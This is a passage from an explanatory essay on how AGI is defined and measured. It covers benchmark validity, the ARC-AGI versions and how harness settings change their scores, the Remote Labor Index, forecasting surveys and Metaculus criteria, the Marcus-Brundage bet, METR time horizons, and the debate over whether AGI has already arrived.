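About 37% of all the benchmarks had a definition for a concept whose meaning is contested (47.8% of those with definitions), and another 21.8% had no definition. Roughly 59% therefore lacked a settled definition of what they measured.

Benchmarks often used tasks chosen for convenience, and 12.3% used only material that was easy to get. This can subtly distort the results. For example, exams that forbid calculators use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score on them won't predict how it handles larger numbers.

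The review is limited because it leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, and because a benchmark can be valid even if its designers never published evidence of its validity. Reviewers who read the same paper also agreed only moderately. But the problems were so common that a few disputed judgements wouldn't change the overall result.

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) had raised the problem four years earlier in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. The title comes from a children's book in which Sesame Street's Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. The museum has a carrot room, a hall of very light things, and a door labelled "Everything Else" that leads outside. Raji and colleagues compared benchmarks of general ability to this museum. The designers of GLUE, a test of general language understanding,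 asked colleagues for suggestions, received 30, and narrowed them down largely on practical grounds such as licensing and file formats. When a Microsoft model beat the human score on GLUE's successor in 2021, the company called this "an important milestone toward general AI".

They concluded that adding more rooms wouldn't help, because no finite set of data can represent general ability. That seems too strong, since a poll of a thousand voters can represent millions if the pollster can draw them from the whole electorate. But nobody has a list of all the tasks that count as "language understanding" or "general intelligence" from which to draw a fair sample, and the concepts are too vague to determine what should be on it.

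Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked for evidence of such problems in benchmark scores. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. Tests of different abilities often agreed as closely as tests of the same ability, so these benchmarks may not measure "reasoning" and "knowledge" separately. Part of the explanation could be that newer models tend to be better at everything, which also weakened Krakauer's general factor.

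Safety benchmarks had the opposite problem, because those that supposedly measured the same concept often ranked models quite differently. Some might be poor tests, or their designers might have meant different things by the same word, and the rankings can't show which. The BBQ benchmark tests whether models rely on social stereotypes when they answer questions, but its accuracy score agreed more closely with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. Companies often report that score as their only bias result when they release a model, so a model that had only become better at reasoning could appear less biased than before.

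### The three versions of ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI avoids some of these problems because Chollet designed it around his own definition of intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. In the first version, from 2019, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. Chollet wanted to measure how well a system could learn something new from very few examples, with as little help as possible from stored knowledge.

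Programs could solve many of these puzzles by trying huge numbers of simple rules until one fitted, which wasn't the ability Chollet had in mind. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with far more computing power. ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025, keeping the grids but combining several rules in each puzzle, which made blind search much harder. In *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), Chollet and colleagues reported that o3 scored 3% on the new puzzles.

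The new version stayed difficult for about a year. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on a contest to solve the puzzles, attributes much of the progress in 2025 to refinement loops, in which a system proposes a program to solve a puzzle, then repeatedly improves it using feedback. According to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the contest and the benchmarks, the best contest entry that year reached 24%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6%. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 had scored 92.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that four contest teams passed the 85% target in December 2026.

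*ARC Prize 2025* nevertheless concluded that the reasoning of leading models was still limited by how well their knowledge covered a subject. Grid puzzles also present all the information at the start, whereas people usually have to find it. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, therefore replaced the puzzles with simple games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists four abilities that the games test: exploring, modelling how the environment works, identifying the goal, and planning how to reach it.

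At first, AI systems could hardly play ARC-AGI-3. Claude Opus 4.6 led the early ranking with 0.50%, according to R&D World, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Even GPT-5.6, which had nearly mastered ARC-AGI-2, scored only 7.8%. This gap suggested that a system could be excellent at grid puzzles and still have almost no ability to learn by acting, though part of the gap turned out to have another cause.

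### What the harness changed

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines how the official harness handled the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, though the model could still see its earlier moves and some brief notes. Once this record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part of it too. A person in the same position would have to work out the game again after each move.

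OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from one action to the next, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48%, so the settings made the same model look fairly close to an ordinary person rather than far below one.

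ARC Prize replied that it used standard settings to keep comparisons between companies fair, according to The Decoder. By September it was testing models both ways, with its standard harness and with an adapter that lets a model use its maker's own memory features. These are the main results:

| Model (2026) | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's test, public games) |
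| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 79% | 97.7% |

The 70.3% is ARC Prize's figure, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The 79% comes from his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

The harness even changes which of the two November models comes first. It also affected GPT-6 Astra's score more than how long the model reasoned. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% on the adapted harness, 34 points higher than its best result on the standard one.

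Many readers never learned about this difference. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a popular comparison set Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and that The Next Web's own coverage had done the same. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a large improvement.

ARC Prize thinks the two harnesses measure different things. The standard one compares models under identical conditions. It provides everything needed to solve the games but leaves each model to choose what to write in its notes, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to succeed this way. The adapted one measures how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it, which is more relevant to someone deciding whether to use the model. It also seems the fairer comparison with people, who don't lose their train of thought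 after every move. However, Chollet's definition doesn't settle whether a system's memory features are part of the system.

### Why ARC Prize doesn't call a perfect score AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. To measure human efficiency, it tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level of a game. The baseline was demanding, because it excluded people who failed the level. With the adapted harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This was a discovery, because ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines.

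Learning these games efficiently doesn't show that a system can learn "any skill", as the definition requires. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result, which isn't true of running a shop or raising a child. ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a top score wouldn't be proof of AGI, so it didn't raise its standard after Astra's success. The benchmark is stronger evidence against a claim of AGI than for one. A system that can't learn games ordinary people pick up in minutes probably lacks something important, but a system that can learn them may lack something else.

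In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Gary Marcus (2026) agrees that success on ARC-AGI isn't proof of AGI, despite the benchmark's name. He suspects Astra will have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

### A benchmark built on paid work

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) comes closer to such tasks. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for. Evaluators compare each result with a human professional's work, and the agent succeeds only if its result is at least as good. The score is the percentage of projects in which the agent succeeds.

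In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. So the model that had almost completely solved ARC-AGI-3 with the adapted harness still fell short of a professional on about four in five projects.

This benchmark's tasks are themselves freelance work, so using its results to make claims about freelance work takes fewer assumptions than it would with a puzzle benchmark. But the all-or-nothing scoring makes progress harder to interpret. An agent whose work on every project is just below professional standard scores zero, and a small improvement could take it to 100%. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% shows that agents can now do many more projects to a professional standard, but not how much the quality of their work improved.

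Both benchmarks would make poor definitions of AGI. If ARC-AGI-3 were the definition, a system could qualify without being able to read a contract or remember last week's work. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score well below full marks.

If the Remote Labor Index were the definition of general intelligence, almost nobody would qualify, because few people have the skills for so many kinds of professional projects. A machine that could learn any of those professions in a month, but hadn't yet done so, would fail too. Another machine might pass because its training data included thousands of similar projects, even if it could learn nothing new. The index also leaves out physical work and anything that people don't pay freelancers to do.

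Neither benchmark tests whether a machine can choose its own problems, which Deutsch requires. In ARC-AGI-3, players have to discover a goal that the game's designers chose, and in freelance work the client chooses the goal.

### Why separate results don't add up

Reynolds's *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (July 2026) argues that well-supported conclusions from separate tests don't automatically support a broader one. This would apply to combining ARC-AGI-3 as evidence of learning, the Remote Labor Index as evidence of practical competence, and other tests for mathematics or science. The AGI score does something similar with human abilities.

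Reynolds gives an example from law. Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of legal questions when it gets all the relevant documents. In a separate study of a product that finds its own documents, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in its drafts. The lawyers' final memos could still be unreliable, because the product could overlook a decisive court ruling in a fifth of cases. Neither study would have detected this, since the model in the first didn't have to search and the lawyers in the second checked only the citations in the drafts.

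To prevent such mistakes, Reynolds recommends comparing five things whenever one study builds on another's conclusion: the system, the cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. The name "Astra" doesn't identify the system precisely enough, because Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with a particular memory arrangement, and a test of professional work might use quite different software around the same model.

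Even when all five match, the combined conclusion can be wrong. Let B be a system's benchmark score, D whether its draft has a fault, and Z whether the final memo has one after a lawyer's review. Then

$$P(Z\mid B)=\sum_{d}P(Z\mid D=d,\,B)\,P(D=d\mid B)$$

To predict faults in the final memos of systems with a given score, we need to know how often those systems' drafts have faults and what share of those faults lawyers catch. An average catch rate for all systems may not be good enough.

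Suppose two systems each write 100 drafts. The higher-scoring system makes few mistakes, but they are omissions that lawyers often miss. The lower-scoring system invents citations, which lawyers always catch. Of the 50 faulty drafts, the lawyers catch 45, or 90%:

| System | Faulty drafts | Caught | Faults left, predicted from the 90% average | Faults actually left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher benchmark score | 10 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
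| Lower benchmark score | 40 | 40 | 4 | 0 |

The prediction puts the systems in the wrong order, although every number that went into it is correct.

Claims of general ability are especially prone to this problem because they go beyond any particular list of tasks. A system that passes tests in law, mathematics and programming may have a general ability, or it may depend on something the tests share, such as short tasks, familiar formats or overlap with its training data. Reynolds takes this point from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Adding a chemistry test won't distinguish between these explanations if it is also short and familiar.

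Benchmarks could still support broad claims even if Reynolds is right. Researchers could check, for instance, whether ARC-AGI-3 scores predict Remote Labor Index scores across many independently built models, and whether the relationship holds for later ones. The few results available so far are mixed. Claude Fable 5.2 did about twice as well as GPT-6 Astra on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects. It also scored higher on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, but slightly lower with the adapted one.

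### Should AGI remain the goal?

Some researchers think the field should give up AGI as its main goal. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, a position paper from 2025, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and 15 co-authors describe six traps that they say talk of AGI makes worse:

| Trap | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | People use the same word and wrongly assume that they share a goal |
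| Supercharging bad science | Vague concepts make claims hard to refute, and researchers can fit an explanation to almost any result |
| Presuming value-neutrality | Researchers treat a choice about what matters as a purely technical one |
| Goal lottery | Money, prestige or luck determines the goal, whatever its merits |
| Generality debt | Developers put off decisions about what a system is for because it is supposed to do everything |
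| Normalised exclusion | Experts in other fields and the people whom AI affects have little say in the goals |

The goal lottery applies most directly to benchmarks. Researchers and companies gain prestige from top scores, whether or not the scores matter. Branford and Kraft describe how OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics, and used the results to promote its model o3. They add that the funding stayed secret until o3's release. Blili-Hamelin's group suspected that ARC-AGI would become another competition for high scores, with extra publicity.

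They recommend that researchers state their goals much more specifically, pursue many goals instead of one, and include more people in choosing them. They acknowledge that better definitions of AGI might avoid some of the traps, but they reply that people often adopt AGI as a goal because they want one unifying vision, and that the word is now too hyped for careful definitions to fix the problem.

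Most of these traps don't depend on the term AGI. Bias benchmarks conflict with one another for reasons unrelated to it, and Raji and colleagues criticized competition for scores on much narrower tasks. Specific goals can mislead researchers too. In the 1960s, AI research concentrated on chess, a very specific goal. According to Raji and colleagues, this led the field to focus on methods for searching through possible moves and to neglect other problems.

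The history of ARC-AGI suggests that a vague goal can be useful if researchers keep revising their tests. If the goal had only been to solve grid puzzles, the work would have been nearly finished by mid-2026. Chollet and his colleagues wanted to measure something broader, so they had a reason to ask what the puzzles left out, and they built games that required exploration. Each version was specific enough for systems to fail it, and its shortcomings helped shape the next. Muehlhauser proposed a similar approach, in which researchers work with a provisional definition and replace it later.

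Constant revision makes it hard to say when the goal has been reached. Chollet has suggested that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer create tests that are easy for humans but impossible for AI. This criterion depends on how inventive the test designers are, since they might fail to think of such a test even though AI still has weaknesses.

The next revision may be the hardest so far because ARC Prize is considering how to test open-ended innovation, for which the designers can't write down the right answers in advance.

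## Why do forecasts of AGI disagree, and do sharper questions help?

Forecasters, like benchmark designers, have to choose a target, and the choice can move the expected date by decades. The clearest evidence is in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 2,778 AI researchers from autumn 2023. Of these, 1,714 estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would be possible, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". For "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, 774 gave estimates. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence would be feasible by 2047, but didn't reach 50% for full automation until 2116.

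### Two questions with nearly the same meaning

In every round of the survey, respondents have given very different dates for when machines will beat people at every task and when they will be able to do every job. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the first round, put full automation of jobs 122 years away. Yet occupations consist largely of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should also be able to do every job. Both questions told respondents to ignore work in which being human matters for its own sake, such as jury service, and to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

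| Survey | Every task (50% chance) | Every occupation (50% chance) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they suggest several possible explanations. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents may have pictured physical work when they thought about occupations but not when they thought about tasks. They may also have estimated when machines would be adopted, despite the instructions. And before they estimated when full automation would arrive, they had to do the same for four particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated.

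That last difference seems especially likely to matter, because a target that includes every occupation is met only when the slowest one is, and these respondents had just been thinking about slow ones. Physical work probably isn't the whole explanation, because the occupations they named most often were in computing and mathematics.

The forecasts also depended on how the question was asked. Respondents who gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence put it 17 years away on average. Others gave the probability that it would arrive within 10, 20 or 40 years, and their answers implied 34 years. The forecasts were also inconsistent with each other, because researchers expected machines to beat people at every task by 2047 but expected AI to take 27 years, until 2050, to solve long-standing mathematical problems.

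Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, pooled the answers about tasks and occupations and took the median instead of the mean. This gave a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He advises against quoting only the 50% date, because a quarter of the experts put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1% and another quarter put it above 60%.

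### Where newer forecasts stand

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that prediction markets and models based on trends in computing power put AGI in the 2030s, and contrasts this with the survey's 2047. But the paper defines AGI mainly as doing *most* economically valuable work at human level, while the survey asked about *every* task, so some of the difference comes from the definitions. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) used another definition, which required machines to do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.

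AI Impacts, which ran the 2023 survey, surveyed over 1,000 researchers again in December 2024. Their median date for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

The Forecasting Research Institute asks a panel of experts about concrete events. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proposed solution to one of these problems, Navier–Stokes, which concerns the motion of fluids, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. In November Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to settle another, the Riemann hypothesis.

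These questions were far more precise than "when will AGI arrive?", but the answers still varied widely. About half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. So forecasts disagree partly because people have different expectations about what machines will be able to do, and not only because the targets are vague.

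*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that shows both kinds of difference. Anthropic's staff and the American public disagree about capabilities, with 91% of staff but only 39% of American adults expecting AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. But only 5% of American workers expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. Many Americans apparently find a Nobel-level discovery easier to imagine than a machine that could do most of their job, so their AGI date would depend heavily on which of these they had in mind.

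### Two forecasters who agree about everything

Suppose Nadia and Tom expect exactly the same progress:

| Ability of the best AI system | Date both expect |
|---|---|
| Matches professionals at most computer work | 2028 |
| Can learn an unfamiliar occupation within a month | 2031 |
| Does housework and factory work as well as people | 2036 |
| Does all of this more cheaply than people | 2041 |

Nadia uses "AGI" for a system that can do most computer work, so she forecasts 2028. Tom uses it for a system that can do everything in the table, so he forecasts 2041. Their forecasts are 13 years apart, even though they would accept the same odds on every row. New evidence about AI could bring their AGI dates together only if it changed the table.

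Differences in definition can distort a survey in the same way. If 100 people share these expectations and 60 of them use Nadia's definition, the median forecast is 2028. If 11 of those 60 switch to Tom's definition, the median jumps to 2041. A newspaper could then report that experts had become much more pessimistic about AI progress, even though none of them had changed their mind about what AI will do or when.

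### Metaculus's lists of criteria

One remedy is to replace the word with a list of tests. Metaculus, a website where people publish probability forecasts, has done this for two levels of AGI. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) is about a system that can do four things that a typical college-educated person could do easily. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* has harder items, which at least some people could complete:

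| Kind of test | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a typed Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner competition's silver prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Language or knowledge | Score 90% on Winograd schemas, which test what a pronoun refers to | Score at least 75% in every subject of MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exams, and 90% on average |
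| Mathematics or programming | Reach the 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics exam from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Solve 90% of interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt |
| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from instructions, using suitable robotic equipment |

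In both cases a single unified system has to do everything, which is meant to rule out the kind of kludge that MIRI described.

The October 2025 forecast for weakly general AI was 17 October 2027, and the March 2026 forecast for general AI was September 2032. Much of that five-year difference could come from the model car task in the general AI question, since a system that did everything else perfectly would still fail if it couldn't control a robot.

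The items are precise enough to argue about productively, but they don't end the arguments. In *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a market on the rival play-money site Manifold, one trader bet against it because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a unified system. It isn't obvious, for example, whether a language model that calls a separate game-playing program is unified. The SAT item is also open to dispute, because a model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more than ten SAT exams, so a strict judge could reject a perfect score.

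When that Manifold market opened, Metaculus's forecast date for weakly general AI was 18 October 2025. By that day, the forecast had moved two years further into the future. A list of requirements like Metaculus's can remain unfinished partly because nobody has much reason to test a leading model on a 1984 Atari game under the exact conditions required.

### The Marcus-Brundage bet

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, tried to avoid that problem when they made a bet in December 2024. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage list ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027:

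| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and explain its plot and characters; do the same for new novels; write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language |
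| The best people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries; translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

A task counts if AI could do it at a reasonable cost, such as $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, even if no one has tried. The systems may be partly tailored to each task, but ten completely separate ones would not qualify. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the result wouldn't depend on advances in robotics.

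Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses if Marcus wins, and Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses if Brundage wins. At those odds, the bet favours Brundage only if his chance of winning is above 20,000/22,000, or about 91%.

The bet is still open. Soon after it was made, forecasters on Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, but that was before the mathematical results of 2026. Even if AI can do all six tasks in the first two rows, Brundage would still need two from the last row. Of the tasks in that row, producing checkable proofs now looks the most achievable. Under a later clarification, an AI has to translate the proofs in 20 suitable papers from different areas of mathematics and get all 20 right. OpenAI's model had already produced Lean proofs for hundreds of its own papers.

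Brundage would then need a prize-worthy book, screenplay or discovery, the vaguest items on the list. The judges might have to decide whether a new construction in theoretical computer science, which has no Nobel Prize, is a "Nobel-calibre" scientific discovery. The bet has a clear deadline and number of tasks, but its outcome could depend on the same sort of judgement as deciding whether a system is AGI.

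### Transformative AI

Another approach is to define the target by its effects. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. AI could do this without human-like breadth, for example if it was superb at scientific research but useless at housework. A system that could learn every human job would not qualify if nobody used it.

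This target is closer to what governments and many forecasters care about, and it avoids arguments over the word "general". But the date depends on adoption, regulation and investment as well as on what AI can do. Nadia and Tom could agree on every row of their table and still disagree about how quickly firms will reorganise around new machines.

Todd compared recent forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that almost everyone had underestimated AI's capabilities. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Most forecasters did correctly predict that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on GDP and employment.

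An effect as large as the industrial revolution is also hard to date. Someone in Manchester in 1790 could have seen new mills without knowing that historians would later treat them as the start of a new era. Forecasters can define such an effect more precisely by choosing a threshold for economic growth, but growth could stay below it while AI completely changed warfare or politics.

### METR's time horizon

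METR's time horizon measures capability instead. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of tasks and then tested AI models on them. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which the model succeeds on half of its attempts. For example, a model that succeeds at 90% of ten-minute tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of ten-hour tasks has a horizon of two hours, however quickly it works.

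The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this horizon had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026 on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. METR treats people's average time on successful attempts at a task as the task's exact length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in those times and found that plausible errors could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. None of the variations changed the doubling time by more than 10%. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a 2.3-fold error shifts the date at which a model reaches a given horizon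 by only about four months.

Fast growth also makes the choice of threshold less important. If the trend continued from 27 hours, models would reach a working month (about 170 hours) in ten months and a working year (about 2,000 hours) in 22. Two people who disagreed about which to require would give dates only a year apart.

The choice of tasks matters much more, and METR's are largely software tasks. Even within software, the time a task takes people may be a better guide to its difficulty for AI at some lengths than at others. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) analysed 228 software tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Transformer's *Against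 the METR graph* criticises people who share the graph as if it showed that AI would soon replace a large share of office workers.

METR now also tests models on more open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new evaluations of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. We therefore can't assume that a 27-hour horizon on tasks with checkable answers also holds for tasks that require judgement.

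Changing the tasks makes the measure more relevant but can make old forecasts harder to score. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this was much too low because a new model had already reached about 12 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra, 2026). That estimate had an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours, since the old set had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. In November METR reported a horizon of 27 hours, which is close to her original prediction but comes from a different set of tasks.

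### What a settled question can leave out

Forecasts of when a machine would solve a Millennium Prize problem show the benefit and the limit of a precise question. Mathematicians can check a proof, so forecasters can find out whether they were right, and it happened decades earlier than most of them expected. But even the leading model still fell short of a professional on most freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, although many people would have expected a machine that could solve such a problem to be able to do almost any other intellectual work too.

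Some forecasters expect the same of Metaculus's harder question. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* lets people bet on whether the system that meets the criteria will be general enough for the market's creator to call it AGI. Traders at one point gave a 76% chance that it wouldn't be. The creator worried that a rigid system, unable to develop truly new abilities for itself, might still pass every test.

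A precise question can also be too strict. One reader of the Marcus-Brundage bet objected that hardly any people could write a Pulitzer-calibre book or make a Nobel-calibre discovery, so a system could be an AGI without doing either. Giving judges more discretion would help with both problems, but forecasters would also have to predict how the judges would use it.

For most purposes, it is more useful to ask forecasters for dates for several precise events, then ask which of those events they would count as AGI. Nadia and Tom would see at once that they disagreed only about the meaning of "AGI". If they had given different dates for housework or for learning a new occupation, they would have a disagreement about timing to investigate.

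## What happens when public claims, contracts and laws rely on the term?

A forecaster can replace "AGI" with a list of separate events, but someone who announces that AGI has arrived, or signs a contract that changes when it does, still needs a decision on whether the term applies. The strongest public argument that AGI has arrived is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a short essay in *Nature* from February 2026 by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, four academics at the University of California San Diego.

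### The case that AGI has arrived

Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They admit that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary", as quoted in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion of their essay on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. But they think people can recognise clear cases without one, such as that humans have general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't, however well it calculates.

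They look for both breadth and depth. Erika Johnson, who wrote about the essay for the university, explains that breadth here means ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, and depth means strong performance within them. The evidence comes in three tiers:

| Tier | Evidence | Had leading models reached it by early 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
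| Expert | Gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | Not claimed, and not required |

Chen and colleagues don't require the third tier because hardly any human has made such a breakthrough. They also don't require perfection, mastery of every subject or a human way of thinking. (The proofs of October and November 2026 arguably belong in the third tier, so their case is stronger now than when they made it.)

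They argue mainly from consistency. We judge whether a stranger is intelligent by what they say and do, without looking inside their head. If a certain amount of this evidence is enough for a person, it should be enough for a machine, unless the two differ in some relevant way. Critics therefore have to name a difference and explain why it matters.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford had already announced the arrival of AGI in a 2023 essay. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, explains that their evidence was that language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas argues that predicting the next word is a special task because it requires a system to learn grammar and a good deal about the world. He suggests that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader range of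 abilities. Some people with brain damage lose language but can still do mathematics, play chess or compose music, but he says language and reasoning aren't cleanly separated in language models.

His standard is lower than that of Chen and colleagues, who require depth as well as generality. He treats generality and level of ability as independent, so he counts the first large language models as general even though they were barely articulate. By his standard, AGI was already several years old in 2026, whereas DeepMind's researchers had put ChatGPT on the lowest rung of their scale.

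### Look-up tables and known mechanisms

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected on Daily Nous that behaviour can't define intelligence. In principle, a large enough look-up table could store a good reply to everything anyone might type. The table would pass any test conducted through a keyboard, but only the people who filled it in would be intelligent.

Such a table could never exist, because there are 30¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10¹⁴⁷, possible messages of 100 characters from an alphabet of 30 symbols, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin accepts that the table can't be built in practice but thinks this doesn't matter, because the example shows that an unintelligent system could produce the right behaviour.

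He also argues that we should consider everything we know about a system, including how it came to exist. A shopper can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but a glance would no longer be enough if the shopper learned that many people had spent years making convincing fake fruit. Similarly, he thinks we should interpret good answers from a person differently from the same answers from a machine that engineers built to produce them.

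The look-up table shows that behaviour isn't a definition of intelligence. This is a weaker objection to Chen and colleagues if they use behaviour as evidence, because evidence can be strong even if some imaginary system would mislead us. The realistic alternative explanation is that a model has memorised its training data, and researchers can test for that. A proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, for example, couldn't have been in the training data because nobody had written one. Maudlin would still want to know how the model found the proof, but that wouldn't matter to Legg and Hutter, whose measure ignores how an agent succeeds. Chollet's formula gives a stored table almost no credit, so this part of the dispute is also a choice between definitions.

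*Nature* later published a reply that made a related objection, Alfredo Vannacci's *AI and the human mind* (2026). Vannacci argues that language models are less mysterious than human minds. Nobody fully understands how the human mind produces behaviour, but engineers built language models to predict tokens, and he thinks this known mechanism explains what the models do without supposing that they are intelligent. To establish AGI, he would require evidence that the mechanism can't fully account for a system's behaviour.

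No computer could meet that requirement, because a computer's mechanism always accounts for its behaviour. Humans would fail it too if neuroscientists ever fully explained how the brain produces behaviour. The Lovelace Test has the same flaw. Knowing what engineers trained a model to do doesn't explain how it does any particular thing. Natural selection favoured brains that helped their owners survive and reproduce, but that doesn't show that brains don't think. In Johnson's article, Bergen similarly says that researchers built highly capable systems without understanding why they had succeeded.

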